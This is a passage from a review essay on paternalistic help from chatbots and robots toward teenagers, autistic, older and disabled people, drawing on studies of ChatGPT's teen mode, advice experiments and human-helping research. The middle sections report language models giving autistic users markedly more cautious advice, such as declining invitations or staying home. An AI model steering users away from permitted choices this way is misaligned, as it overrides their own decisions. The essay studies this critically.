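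The tests mostly found missed alerts. Common Sense Media's testers created more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents and used them to talk explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some test accounts had been linked for less time, so they show little about the detector itself. However, Fowler (2026) says in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that alerts also failed well after the three hours had passed.

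Longer testing on older accounts produced four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. The two after the launch arrived within an hour. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on weeks of accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. That fits the results, but the older accounts had also sent hundreds of prompts, so they had many more chances to trigger an alert. Comparing old and new accounts that send the same few messages would distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, a parent who expects to be alerted to a first disclosure could be badly mistaken.

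### Crisis help when the age is known

The teen accounts stated the ages of their invented personas, so these failures don't come from misjudging age. Misjudged age doesn't explain the advice ChatGPT gave in a crisis either. Psychiatrists picked 201 prompts that should lead to a crisis resource, such as a hotline, and the testers ran them on accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch.

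| What the reply did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any medical or crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

*Share of replies to the 201 prompts, from Common Sense Media.*

The results varied widely by topic. On depression, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while on substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. On suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, although 88% of replies gave some kind of resource both times. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists judged that none of them needed one. A teenager who keeps getting unnecessary referrals may stop reading them.

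ChatGPT also asked questions far less often after the launch. Virtually all its earlier replies to these prompts contained at least one, often to check whether the user was in danger at that moment, but only 13% of the later replies did. One tester wrote that a cut was deep and its edges wouldn't stay closed, and a nurse would probably have asked about the bleeding first.

It isn't clear that teen mode caused the decline. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, and the testers didn't run the same prompts on adult accounts over that period. Clinicians also judged much of the content of the replies to be sound. For example, ChatGPT refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum calorie count, and recognised a stopped period and near-fainting as signs of danger.

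Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the protections work. That remedy may not work, since teenagers who lie about their age would presumably keep using the adult version. But the results are a fairly strong reason not to judge a protective system by how well it recognises the people it is meant to protect.

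### Different advice for autistic users

Changed advice is harder for a user to notice than a refusal. If someone asks whether to go to a party and an AI system says a quiet night in would be fine, they have no way of knowing what it would have told another user.

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* by asking language models for advice with and without a statement that the user was autistic. This isn't appearance-based inference either, because the user discloses being autistic, as many autistic people do in the hope of better advice. Any error would come at the third step, in what the model assumes an autistic person needs.

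The researchers started from twelve documented stereotypes about autistic people, including that they are introverted, obsessive, dangerous or uninterested in romance. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma with two options. In the introversion dilemma, colleagues are going out for drinks and the user, tired after a long day, asks whether to join them or politely decline. Six models then wrote variations, giving 120 scenarios for each stereotype.

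To check that each scenario tested its stereotype, the researchers first added a sentence giving the user the trait or its opposite, such as "I have poor social skills" or "I have good social skills". This changed the advice significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. They then ran the scenarios both without any statement about autism and with one of five versions of "I am autistic". In all, they collected about 345,000 answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3.

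Mentioning autism changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations, mostly making it more cautious. The models more often told autistic users to decline invitations, stick with what they knew, avoid confrontations and stay home instead of going on a date. On average, the models were about 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining an invitation when the prompt mentioned autism. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining in 892 of 1,200 answers when the user was autistic and in 186 of 1,200 when the prompt didn't mention autism.

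Wohn and colleagues measure each shift as a gap, the difference between the two rates divided by the larger rate. For Haiku and invitations, the rates are about 74% and 15.5%, so the gap is 0.79.

| Type of decision | Largest gap | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Declining a social invitation | 0.79 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Sticking with a familiar choice | 0.73 | DeepSeek V3 |
| Going on a date or staying home | 0.40 | Llama 4 Scout |
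| Confronting someone | 0.20 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

On this measure, a rise from 5% to 10% would score 0.5, although it would change the advice for only one user in twenty. The score also depends on which answer one counts. Counting Haiku's recommendations to join the colleagues, instead of those to decline, would give the same shift a score of 0.70. Haiku's shift is striking even in raw percentages. In scenarios about honesty, meanness and low intelligence, mentioning autism made almost no difference.

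Stereotypes explain only part of the pattern. If a model simply treated "autistic" as meaning "uninterested in romance", saying that a user was autistic should have changed its advice most in the same scenarios as saying that the user was uninterested in romance. But for dating and confrontation, the two sets of changes hardly matched. The models may have been following something more like a general rule to be careful with this user. That would be closer to paternalism than to a mistaken belief about autistic people, and correcting the belief might not remove the caution.

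OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the others have since replaced these models, so the exact figures are out of date. The models also had to choose between two options, whereas in ordinary conversation they can give reasons on both sides. The experiment doesn't show which advice was better. Some people in the scenarios are exhausted, and going home may be the right decision whoever they are.

### What autistic people thought of the advice

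Wohn and colleagues then showed examples to 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65. Their opinions varied widely, sometimes about the same answer. One woman was furious that a model discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, because she thought such advice could seriously damage a person's life. Another participant thought the advice made sense in that situation.

One participant appreciated the caution because she didn't want a chatbot pushing her into something that would end in burnout. Another said the advice was "keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Several liked the style of the adapted answers, which were more direct and gave specific things to do. One man found the ordinary answers wordy and vague. But the directness could also seem cold, which explains the remark about Spock in the paper's title.

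Some participants changed their minds after reading a model's explanation. One woman had assumed from a bar chart that the reasoning was condescending, and was surprised that it was about the autistic person's comfort. The explanation may have corrected an unfair first impression, but it may also have made a biased pattern look reasonable, because any single cautious answer is easy to justify. The bias shows up only across hundreds of answers, and a user of a real chatbot would see the explanation but not the chart.

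Most of the participants would still tell a chatbot that they were autistic, including some of its harshest critics. Only one said he wouldn't. So a model probably shouldn't ignore what they tell it. Wohn and colleagues also argue that someone who mentions their autism expects it to make some difference. A wrongly cautious answer can make them miss a chance they might have taken, but the opposite advice has drawbacks too, as the woman who was grateful for the caution shows.

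### Older and physically disabled users

The same method would work for other groups. Researchers could replace "I am autistic" with "I am 78" or "I use a wheelchair" and see whether the models start advising against a hiking trip, a new job or a date. The results may not be the same, because the stereotypes differ. A model that advises autistic users against going to parties might encourage a wheelchair user to go to one but discourage her from travelling there alone.

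The picture experiment by Panda and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that the problem extends beyond autism, although inventing details in a description is different from advising someone to stay at home.

Good adaptations are also easier to identify for these groups. If a wheelchair user asks for a restaurant, she will probably want one without steps, so a model should take the wheelchair into account. If she asks which of two job offers to take, the wheelchair may matter for the commute, but it isn't a reason to recommend the less demanding job. An audit would need both kinds of question, and it shouldn't count every difference as bias, because that would penalise a model for recommending a restaurant without steps.

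### Physical help from robots

Robots may also change how much physical help they give, and the resulting losses are harder to reverse. A user can skip an unwanted paragraph, but a blind traveller can lose her bearings before a robot lets go of her arm. Unwanted physical help may also make a person lose their balance or miss the daily practice that maintains a skill.

Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, distinguish several ways a robot's behaviour can come to suit a user. In customisation, users choose the settings. In adaptation, the robot responds to the situation or to cues that hold for a whole population, without keeping a model of the individual. The robot that grabs anyone with a white cane is adapting. The researchers warn that such systems, which often assume an average user, can work smoothly while failing to account for what a particular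 person needs or can do.

They also think that a physical body makes these risks greater. In the healthcare studies they cite, people followed instructions from a robot more readily than instructions on a tablet, and a review of 65 studies found that people generally perceive a physical robot more favourably than a virtual one. The evidence on trust is mixed, since some studies found no difference between a robot and a smart speaker or an on-screen character. These findings don't show how a robot behaves when its software has information about a person's age or disability, but they do suggest that overcautious advice might influence people more when it comes from a care robot than from a chat window.

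A robot run by a language model could also act on its own advice. Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease asks his care robot to bring his coat so that he can go for a walk. A chatbot could only advise him against going, but a robot could interfere by leaving the coat in the cupboard. A test for this would have to give the robot the same request with and without the diagnosis, and record what it does as well as what it says.

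### What developers' rules say about age

OpenAI's Model Spec, last revised in October 2026, is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The Model Spec is now organised around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

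OpenAI's Model Spec warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as their decision. According to Mowshowitz, the Spec's new pages on context say that models should use what they know about a user to adjust their answers, but shouldn't overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of a request. By that standard, a model could mention burnout to an autistic user who asks about a party, but shouldn't assume that they would rather stay home.

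The rules for teenagers, by contrast, begin with a commitment to put teen safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals. OpenAI presents age prediction as the way to protect users under 18 while still treating adults like adults. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how accurate the predictions are. When the system puts an adult in teen mode, it does the opposite of what the Spec says about agency, and a 13-year-old with an adult account gets none of the added protection.

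Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is a constitution for its model Claude. According to Mowshowitz, the constitution emphasizes character and virtue, while the Model Spec relies on principles and rules of action. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should treat users as adult members of the public unless there are signs otherwise. It should adjust its answers if there are explicit or implicit indications that a user is a minor, but avoid unfounded assumptions about age based on indirect or inconclusive information.

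Time of day and account age look like that kind of information. The comparison is imperfect, because the constitution covers how Claude should behave in a conversation, while OpenAI's age prediction is separate software that classifies accounts. A company could follow Anthropic's rule in its chatbot and still run a classifier in the background. But a system that treats users as adults unless there is good evidence otherwise will miss more children who reveal little about their age, while one that defaults to teen mode when unsure will restrict more adults.

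Users can correct a chatbot's guess during a conversation more easily than they can correct their account category. If a chatbot wrongly takes a woman for a teenager, she can write that she is 34, and it can change its next answer. If OpenAI has put her in the wrong account category, she has to provide a selfie or an identity document. This requirement makes it harder for children to get the adult version by lying about their age, which is presumably why OpenAI has it.

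## How people respond to help they did not ask for

Most of the evidence on how unrequested help affects people comes from encounters with human helpers, such as strangers in the street, shop assistants and carers. Some of it comes from experiments, but much comes from small interview studies and people's own accounts.

### Pity, help and neglect

*A model of (often mixed) stereotype content* (2002) introduced the stereotype content model, according to which people judge social groups by their warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can carry out their intentions). People tend to see groups that compete with them as cold, and groups with low status as incompetent. A low-status group that competes with nobody therefore seems warm but not very capable, which is how people usually see older and disabled people.

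*Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2008) reviews surveys in which people rated "elderly people" 3.78 out of 5 for warmth and 2.63 for competence on average. They were rated warmer than 22 of 24 groups and less competent than 18. *Disability's Incompetent-but-Warm Stereotype Guides Selective Empathy* (Wu and Fiske, 2019) reports the same pattern for disabled people in 15 countries, including India, Norway and Uganda. It adds that people wrongly assume a physical limitation affects the mind too. The warmth ratings may partly reflect politeness, since most people know they aren't supposed to say bad things about disabled people.

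An extension of the model predicts how people will treat each kind of group.

| How people see the group | Typical emotion | Predicted treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Admiration | Help and cooperation |
| Warm but incompetent | Pity | Help, but also neglect |
| Cold but competent | Envy | Cooperation, but also attack |
| Cold and incompetent | Contempt | Attack and neglect |

Pity combines compassion with a sense of being better off than the other person. It moves people to help, but it is unpleasant to feel, so they may also avoid the person they pity. People may open doors for a man all day but never talk to him. In *Back into Life—With a Power Wheelchair*, a German study of survivors of severe strokes, a man called Lukas described going to restaurants with family or friends and being the only one not offered a menu. He concluded that "if you're in a wheelchair, you're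 automatically stupid".

Cuddy and her co-authors tested these predictions in a telephone survey of 571 US adults, each of whom rated four groups from a list of 20. The survey asked how Americans in general treat each group, so it measured beliefs about behaviour. Groups that attracted more pity were also reported to receive more help and protection (a correlation of 0.51) and more exclusion and demeaning treatment (0.65). Experiments with an invented immigrant group gave similar results and are better evidence that the stereotypes cause the treatment, though they measured only how students expected people to behave.

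Contrary evidence doesn't easily shift the stereotype. In an experiment that Cuddy and colleagues describe, participants did not rate an elderly man as more competent when they were given information that he was, and they found him warmer when he behaved less competently. A human colleague might also underestimate the grey-haired engineer, even after seeing evidence of competence.

However, Soetemans and Jackson found in *The Influence of Accessibility on Perceptions of People with Disabilities* that students saw disabled people as more competent, and pitied them less, in accessible settings. According to *Disability stereotyping is shaped by stigma characteristics*, people see those with visible disabilities as warmer but less competent than those with invisible ones. A white cane may therefore lead passers-by to make the same inference as the station robot.

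### Unneeded help, the wrong help and no help

For *Encounters of help* (2025), Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova interviewed six disabled people in Britain for about an hour each. Three were men with visible disabilities, including a wheelchair user and a man with severe sight loss. The other three were women whose disabilities mostly don't show. Between them they described help they didn't need, help that was wrong for them, and times when they needed help and got none.

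One of the women told the researchers about men on trains who tried to take her bag while they were still offering to help, and then put it on a high rack. She hadn't needed help, but if they got off before she did, she would need it to get the bag down.

The same woman stays out of a busy coffee shop if she can't see a free table near the counter, because she can't carry her drink far and doesn't expect anyone to offer to help. Another woman sometimes says "excuse me" twice to a stranger, gets no answer and moves on to somebody else. On buses, passengers give dirty looks to people with non-visible disabilities who sit in seats reserved for disabled people. When the woman with the bag uses a stick, people help her without being asked.

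The participants mostly welcomed offers of help. One man said he wanted the help about 70% of the time and wished more people would approach him, because asking every day made him feel like a nuisance. His figure is far higher than the 15% for over-70s in the invented station, probably because strangers tend to offer help when they can see that someone is having difficulty.

Four of the six participants rarely received offers of help, which the researchers think may explain why the offers were so welcome. Someone who constantly gets offers of help with things they can easily do might feel differently. Six volunteers are also too few to establish how common each experience is, or whether people with visible disabilities generally get more offers. The man with severe sight loss seldom got offers and found them refreshing, but other blind people describe strangers touching them every day.

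An earlier study by Braithwaite and Eckstein (2003), based on interviews with 30 people who had visible physical disabilities, found less enthusiasm for offers of help. The participants preferred to ask for help themselves, or to accept an offer when they clearly needed it. They disliked helpers who treated them like children or drew attention to them by making a fuss, and they felt unsafe when a helper ignored their directions. A helper needs to keep listening even after an offer is accepted, because lifting the wrong part of a wheelchair over a kerb, for example, can hurt the person in it.

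People also consider how their response to an offer might affect others who need help later. The man with severe sight loss told Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova that he declines gently so that the stranger will still offer help to the next visually impaired person. Declining gently takes some effort, which the stranger probably never notices.

An offer can be unwelcome even when the helper is right about the need and asks politely. The stroke survivors in *Back into Life—With a Power Wheelchair* liked it when a shop had steps and an assistant came out to ask what they wanted. But one of them felt a waitress had gone too far by offering to help her use a café toilet that wasn't accessible. She could manage the few steps with her brother, but wouldn't do it with a stranger.

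The most reassuring evidence comes from an older observational study, *Help between disabled and ablebodied persons*. The researchers watched people in a sheltered workshop, a social group and a university with many disabled students. They saw a lot of help, few offers or requests, and no negative reactions. Some people who seemed to need help didn't get it. People in places like these often know each other's habits, so they may not need to ask. An observer can also miss resentment that the person helped is too polite to show.

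### What happens to people who refuse

The psychologist Katie Wang and colleagues have tested how others judge a disabled person who objects to unwanted help. In the first two experiments, which Wang summarises in *Disability Stereotypes and Biases*, people read about Mary, a 22-year-old blind woman who travels independently with a white cane and stops to ask a pedestrian for directions. In the patronising version, the pedestrian grabs her arm and insists on taking her to her destination. In the hostile version, the pedestrian tells her to go home. Mary asked for directions, so the patronising version involves the wrong help as well as help she didn't agree to.

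In the first experiment in *Consequences for disabled people who confront patronizing help* (Stueven, 2021), 166 sighted and 102 blind participants rated how appropriate a pedestrian's behaviour was. Sighted people found grabbing relatively appropriate and hostility highly inappropriate, while blind people found both highly inappropriate. This difference between the groups had a partial eta squared of 0.09, which means it accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings that the experiment's other factors didn't explain. Psychologists usually call this a medium effect.

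In the second experiment, 249 people read a version in which Mary either went along with the pedestrian or objected, saying that she could handle herself and had only wanted simple directions. They then rated her warmth from 1 to 7. When Mary objected, they rated her about 1.5 points less warm if the pedestrian had patronised her by grabbing her than if the pedestrian had been hostile. Objecting also lowered her warmth ratings more after patronising than after hostile treatment (effect size 0.08).

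Wang's explanation is that people thought Mary had less to complain about when she was grabbed. Participants who read the patronising version rated the pedestrian's behaviour nearly two points more appropriate, and each extra point went with a drop of about a third of a point in their rating of Mary's warmth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.65, so this explanation accounts for a little under half of the 1.5-point gap. The calculation can't prove that how people judged the pedestrian affected how they judged Mary, since people who disliked her reply might have excused the pedestrian because of it.

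*Consequences of Confronting Patronizing Help for People with Disabilities* (2019) reports two further experiments. In one, 137 participants rated a blind person before and after that person objected to patronising help. They rated the person as ruder and less warm afterwards, regardless of the person's gender. In the other, 368 participants read about a pedestrian who grabbed someone and tried to steer them across a street. The person, who was either blind or using a wheelchair, said they didn't need help. Participants rated both lower for objecting, but the blind person's ratings fell further, and participants thought it more appropriate to grab the blind person. Wang suspects that people see blindness as involving more dependence, though the experiment didn't test that.

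These results suggest that a disabled person's acceptance of help is poor evidence that they welcomed it. If objecting makes people dislike her, Mary has a reason to accept the pedestrian's help even when she is furious. A company that counted every completed assist as a success would, like the pedestrian, be mistaking acceptance for welcome.

In *Help That Hurts*, an experiment by Thompson and Strickland-Hughes (2024), 205 younger and 216 older adults read about an older woman, with or without a cane, who either reluctantly accepted unnecessary help or politely objected to it. When she objected, participants' ratings of her warmth and competence went up, and they thought she needed less help. The increases were larger among older participants. Younger ones rated her as warmer after she objected only if she had a cane.

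Several differences could explain the conflict. The older woman replied more politely than Mary. The older woman's helper may also have been easier to refuse, since she didn't have to tell anyone to let go of her arm. And some participants were old enough to have received that kind of help themselves. An experiment in which both women used the same words would help to separate these explanations. For now, it seems that people often judge blind people more harshly for refusing help, but that this isn't inevitable.

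Some people find effective ways to object. *How adults with cerebral palsy successfully confront and cope with ableism* collected 23 examples from participants. Their methods included correcting a stranger's misconceptions, asking someone else to speak up, making the other person uncomfortable and leaving. Because the researchers asked about successes, the examples don't show how often objecting fails.

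### Being grabbed

A blind person who uses a cane relies on it to find kerbs and obstacles. Someone who seizes the arm holding the cane stops them from using it while pulling them in a direction they didn't choose. The blind person may not know who is pulling them, or where to. Normally, a blind person being guided holds the guide's arm and can let go.

The British campaigner Amy Kavanagh, who is visually impaired, says that strangers touch her every day. In *As A Disabled Woman, I'm Harassed On The Street Daily*, she recalls people pulling her onto the wrong train and dragging her into moving traffic. When a stranger takes hold of her without speaking, she says, she can't tell whether it is an attempt to help or another sexual assault, so the stranger's good intentions don't reduce her fear.

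*What Do You Do When Sighted People Grab Your Arm in Public?* (American Foundation for the Blind, 2016) includes a letter from a blind person who described losing their balance when strangers grabbed them. The strangers also shouted, as if the writer were deaf, which gave the writer headaches. The writer had begun staying at home to avoid these encounters. Unwanted help can therefore make someone less independent even if it doesn't cause a fall.

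Unrequested help carries different risks for people with other disabilities. The University of Washington's *Disability Stigma and Your Patients* warns medical staff that touching people with some physical conditions can cause pain or upset their balance, and tells staff not to handle a patient's mobility device without consent. Pushing an occupied wheelchair without warning may trap the user's fingers in the wheels or tip the user forward at a kerb.

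Kavanagh began tweeting about these experiences in 2018, soon after she started using a white cane. According to Enable Magazine's *Just Ask, Don't Grab*, she created the hashtag #JustAskDontGrab so that other disabled people could share theirs. The campaign teaches the public six steps for offering help respectfully. The University of Greenwich's *Disabled Women, Sexual Harassment and Assault* says her talk there covered how bystanders can support someone after unwanted touching. In a 2022 Oxford lecture, she drew on the accounts of hundreds of disabled people.

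Those accounts leave little doubt that this grabbing happens to many people and can put them in danger. They can't show how common it is among disabled people or how often it causes injury, because people with bad experiences have the most reason to use the hashtag. Injury counts would help estimate the harm, though some disability scholars would call the grabbing unjust even if it never hurt anyone.

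### Older people in care

In care homes, older people may receive unrequested help many times a day, including elderspeak, which is speech that staff have simplified for them. For *Elderspeak Communication: Impact on Dementia Care* (2009), Kristine Williams and colleagues filmed staff caring for 20 nursing-home residents with dementia and compared how often residents resisted care, for example by pulling away or shouting. The estimated probability of resistance was 0.55 when staff used elderspeak and 0.26 when they talked normally.

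Part of that difference could arise because carers use a soothing voice with residents who are already upset. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a trial, published in 2017 as *A Communication Intervention to Reduce Resistiveness in Dementia Care*, that randomly assigned 13 nursing homes to receive communication training or not. After the training, elderspeak fell by about 14 percentage points from about 35%. Resistance fell by about 15 points from about 36%, and tended to fall most where elderspeak had fallen most. This makes it more likely that elderspeak causes some of the resistance, although the training may also have changed how staff treated residents in other ways.

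Some kinds of simplification are helpful. Kemper and Harden's *Experimentally Disentangling What's Beneficial About Elderspeak From What's Not* (1999) tested the features of elderspeak separately by having older adults follow spoken instructions. They did better when the speaker used fewer nested clauses and added explanatory detail. Short sentences, slow speech and a high pitch didn't improve their performance, and made them report more trouble communicating. The engineer's AI assistant therefore chose badly when it slowed its speech, shortened its sentences and removed detail.

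Physical help can also make people worse at a task. In *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (1982), Avorn and Langer gave 72 residents a simple jigsaw puzzle to do over several sessions. Staff physically helped some residents, only encouraged others, and left a third group alone. The residents who were physically helped got worse at the puzzle, while those who were encouraged improved.

There are two likely reasons. The helped residents had less practice at doing the puzzle themselves, and they may also have taken the help as a sign that they couldn't do it. The Communication Predicament of Aging model, described earlier, relies mainly on the second. A jigsaw puzzle is a small, artificial task, but dressing and walking also need practice, and a carer in a hurry has good reason to do up a resident's buttons for her.

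Residents who can't do up their own buttons need someone to do it for them. The puzzle experiment supports encouraging people who can manage a task, but not leaving everyone to struggle.

### What carries over to machines

The physical effects, such as lost balance or lost practice, probably carry over most directly to help from a machine. A bag on a high rack is just as hard to reach if a robot put it there. Slow or high-pitched speech from a machine should also affect understanding in a similar way, because the effect depends on how the speech sounds. Elderspeak from a machine might provoke resistance in people with dementia, but that is less certain because Williams and colleagues studied human staff, whose manner may have differed in ways besides their speech.

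The effects of pity are harder to apply to robots, which don't feel superior to anyone or avoid wheelchair users out of sadness. But their designers may share the stereotype, and may build a robot that helps wheelchair users with everything and never asks what they think. People might then feel insulted by the designers, or by the robot itself if they see it as having intentions.

There is some evidence that people's response to unrequested touch depends on what they think it is for. In *Touched by a Robot* (2011), Chen, King and colleagues had a robotic nurse wipe the forearms of 56 people. Participants responded more favourably when they believed the robot meant to clean their arm than when they believed it meant to comfort them, although its movements were the same. Surprisingly, they responded less favourably when the robot told them what it was about to do. They had volunteered, though,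 so this is weak evidence about how strangers in a public place such as a station would react to being touched without warning.

Refusing a robot may be easier than refusing a person. The man who declines gently so that people will still offer help to the next visually impaired person wouldn't need to do that with a robot, unless its software made it less likely to offer help after a refusal. One woman Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova interviewed already prefers to order drinks by phone, because the drink comes to her table and she doesn't have to explain why she can't carry it. But Wang's participants were onlookers judging a story, and onlookers might also think a blind woman was rude if she snapped at a helpful robot.

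Studies that directly compare humans and robots mostly concern other kinds of service. *Robots Do Not Judge* (Holthöwer and van Doorn, 2023) found that people felt less embarrassed being served by a robot than by a person in situations such as buying an embarrassing product. The stroke survivor who turned down the waitress might therefore be more willing to accept a machine's help in the toilet, though this is a guess, and she would also have to trust the machine not to drop her.

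A more useful experiment would have a person and a robot give disabled and older people the same unrequested help, such as picking up a bag. It could record whether they object, how they feel afterwards and how onlookers judge them. If people objected to the robot more often but were equally annoyed by both, that would suggest that some who quietly accept a person's help don't want it either.

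## Disability-ethics critiques of imposed help

Many disability scholars would object to a robot's unrequested help even if disabled people minded it much less than unrequested help from a person. These scholars care about how help feels and whether it makes someone lose their balance, but also about who decided that a disabled person needed it, and on what assumptions.

### When disability is the only reason

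Ghosh and colleagues applied this objection to robots in 2024. They use the term "ableist paternalism" for well-meant interference justified only by disability. It includes unwanted help, treating adults like children, and dismissing people's decisions on the assumption that they don't know what they want.

The word "only" makes this definition narrow. Hardly anyone who takes a blind woman's arm would say they did it just because she was blind; they would mention the traffic or the stairs. Ghosh and colleagues accept that it can be hard to tell what part prejudice plays. One way to check is to vary the disability while keeping the danger the same, much as researchers did when they compared chatbots' advice with and without a mention of autism. If a helper stops a blind woman from using a steep staircase but lets a sighted man use it while carrying a large box, and he is just as likely to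 fall, then the risk of a fall can't be the helper's whole reason.

Ghosh and colleagues define robot-mediated paternalism much more broadly, requiring only that the user doesn't want the intended benefit or doesn't know about it. The robot's overall purpose may be paternalistic, or only the way it pursues that purpose. Their conference poster gives the example of a robot intended to promote healthy eating, which might nudge its user to cook healthy recipes or physically remove unhealthy food. A user who had asked for help with his diet could welcome the recipes but still be angry that the robot removed his food.

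The definition is probably too broad because it includes everyone who doesn't know the aim of the help. If a powered wheelchair accelerates gently to protect its user's back, few users would know or mind, but the definition would count it as paternalism. Ghosh and colleagues have a good reason to include unawareness, since they worry about health apps that steer people without their noticing. A narrower definition could cover only what users would object to if they found out, but designers would then have to guess what disabled people would object to, and they often guess badly.

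### María and her son

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. María, an older woman, has had a stroke that affected her memory, vision and balance. She lives alone and is at risk of another stroke, but she refuses a visiting nurse or a move to assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a social robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts. María dislikes the idea and says she can take care of herself.

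The robot's presence could be paternalistic if Matthew imposes it on his mother, María, and so could each alert it sends him without her consent. Ghosh and colleagues think mother and son need to decide together about both the robot and the alerts. They leave open what should happen if the two can't agree, whether María's clinician has a say, and what to do if María freely accepts the robot but it then behaves paternalistically.

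Unlike the station robot, Matthew knows the person he wants to help, and the danger is real. If he would also want alerts from a fit mother who went sailing alone, his worry probably isn't ableist. Installing the robot after María had said no would still be paternalistic.

"Deciding together" seems to give Matthew too much power. The robot would stand in María's home and report on her life. If they can't agree, the principle that disabled people should control their own lives suggests her view should prevail. Matthew can argue, plead and explain how frightened he is, but that doesn't entitle him to share in the decision. Her memory problems might complicate this, though having trouble remembering things is different from being unable to decide.

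María and Matthew may also be able to agree on a robot that reports less. María objects to one that alerts Matthew every time something happens, but she might accept one that called an ambulance after a fall and did not report that she had skipped breakfast.

### Decisions made before the robot arrives

Other people have made most of the decisions about the robot by the time María refuses it, so Ghosh and colleagues look for ableist paternalism at three levels.

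The first level is structural and concerns the unequal power, knowledge and interests of the people involved. If Matthew is paying, for example, the manufacturer has a reason to build what worried sons want. The second is the design process, from the first idea through development and deployment to the robot's withdrawal, in which people decide what counts as a benefit to the user. Somebody decided that alerting a relative would benefit María, although much of the benefit is Matthew's peace of mind. The third is the interaction itself, such as an alert that the robot sends against María's wishes.

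The levels affect one another, but teaching the robot to ask politely before each alert would not change the first two. Ghosh and colleagues planned to turn the framework into a checklist of questions for designers because they doubted that one set of rules could fit every case. A checklist could force a company to state its reasons, but the company might answer every question honestly and still side with the son. Tufts University's *HRI Accessibility Lecture and Activity*, a teaching resource for robotics students, more directly tells them to make sure their technology supports disabled users' goals, not just those of clinicians or caregivers.

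Andriella and colleagues count the erosion of autonomy among the main risks of personalised robots. An obvious remedy is to let users set up the robot themselves, but the same researchers point out that choosing settings takes effort and disadvantages people who lack the time, confidence or technical knowledge. María has the right to turn off the alerts, but with poor vision and memory she may not be able to find the menu.

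### Technoableism

Ashley Shew, who studies disability and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "technoableism" for the belief that technology should eliminate disability and that doing so is plainly good. People who hold this belief often describe their products as empowering. In a 2020 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Shew argues that ableism shapes designers' ideas about how bodies and minds ought to function, and therefore about who will benefit from AI.

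In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Shew gives the example of the cochlear implant, a device that gives some deaf people a sense of sound. Doctors' recommendation to implant it in children met strong opposition in the Deaf community. Shew thinks this reaction exposed a preference for hearing people over deaf people. Some Deaf people don't consider themselves disabled, so a device presented as a cure can seem to them like an attempt to correct something that wasn't wrong.

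Parents who wait for the child's own view are also making a choice, because spoken language is harder to learn later. Shew's criticism therefore seems stronger against a clinic that presents the implant as the only sensible option than against parents who choose it after learning about both implants and sign language. The technoableist makes judgements about other people's bodies, so the criticism also doesn't apply to a man who wants his own chronic pain gone.

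### The disability dongle

Liz Jackson, a founding member of the advocacy group The Disabled List, calls some of the resulting products disability dongles. *A Community Response to a #DisabilityDongle* (Jackson, 2019) defines a disability dongle as a "well intended elegant, yet useless solution to a problem we never knew we had".

CASTAC's *Disability Dongle*, an essay by Jackson, Alex Haagaard and Rua Williams for an anthropology blog, traces the history of one such product, the vibrating shoe for blind people. An engineer in India began developing a shoe called Lechal in 2011. The company's website presented it as a problem that the white cane had changed little in more than a century. Jackson and her co-authors reply that the cane has lasted because it is reliable, fairly cheap and does what its users need. A few months after Lechal's launch, students in Texas appeared on the news for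 inventing a similar shoe, which one of them demonstrated while blindfolded.

Lechal eventually went on sale. After Jackson and her co-authors excluded nine unverified Amazon ratings and reviews, the rest averaged 2.5 stars out of 5 and included complaints that the navigation didn't work. The reviews are decent evidence that Lechal was a poor product, but weaker evidence that it addressed an imaginary problem. A cane helps its user find the kerb but not work out which street to take, and one critical reviewer liked the concept.

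Later shoemakers consulted blind people. The Austrian company behind Innomake, a €3,200 system that detects obstacles, had a partner who joined because of his own visual impairment. Jackson and her co-authors object that designers still choose whom to consult, what to ask and which answers matter, so the people they consult may only endorse a product the designers had already imagined. This is a fair warning about how companies use consultation, but if a disabled developer's involvement can't count in a product's favour, it is hard to see what could. A better test would be whether blind people buy the shoes and still wear them a year later, which is roughly what the word "useless" in Jackson's original definition implies.

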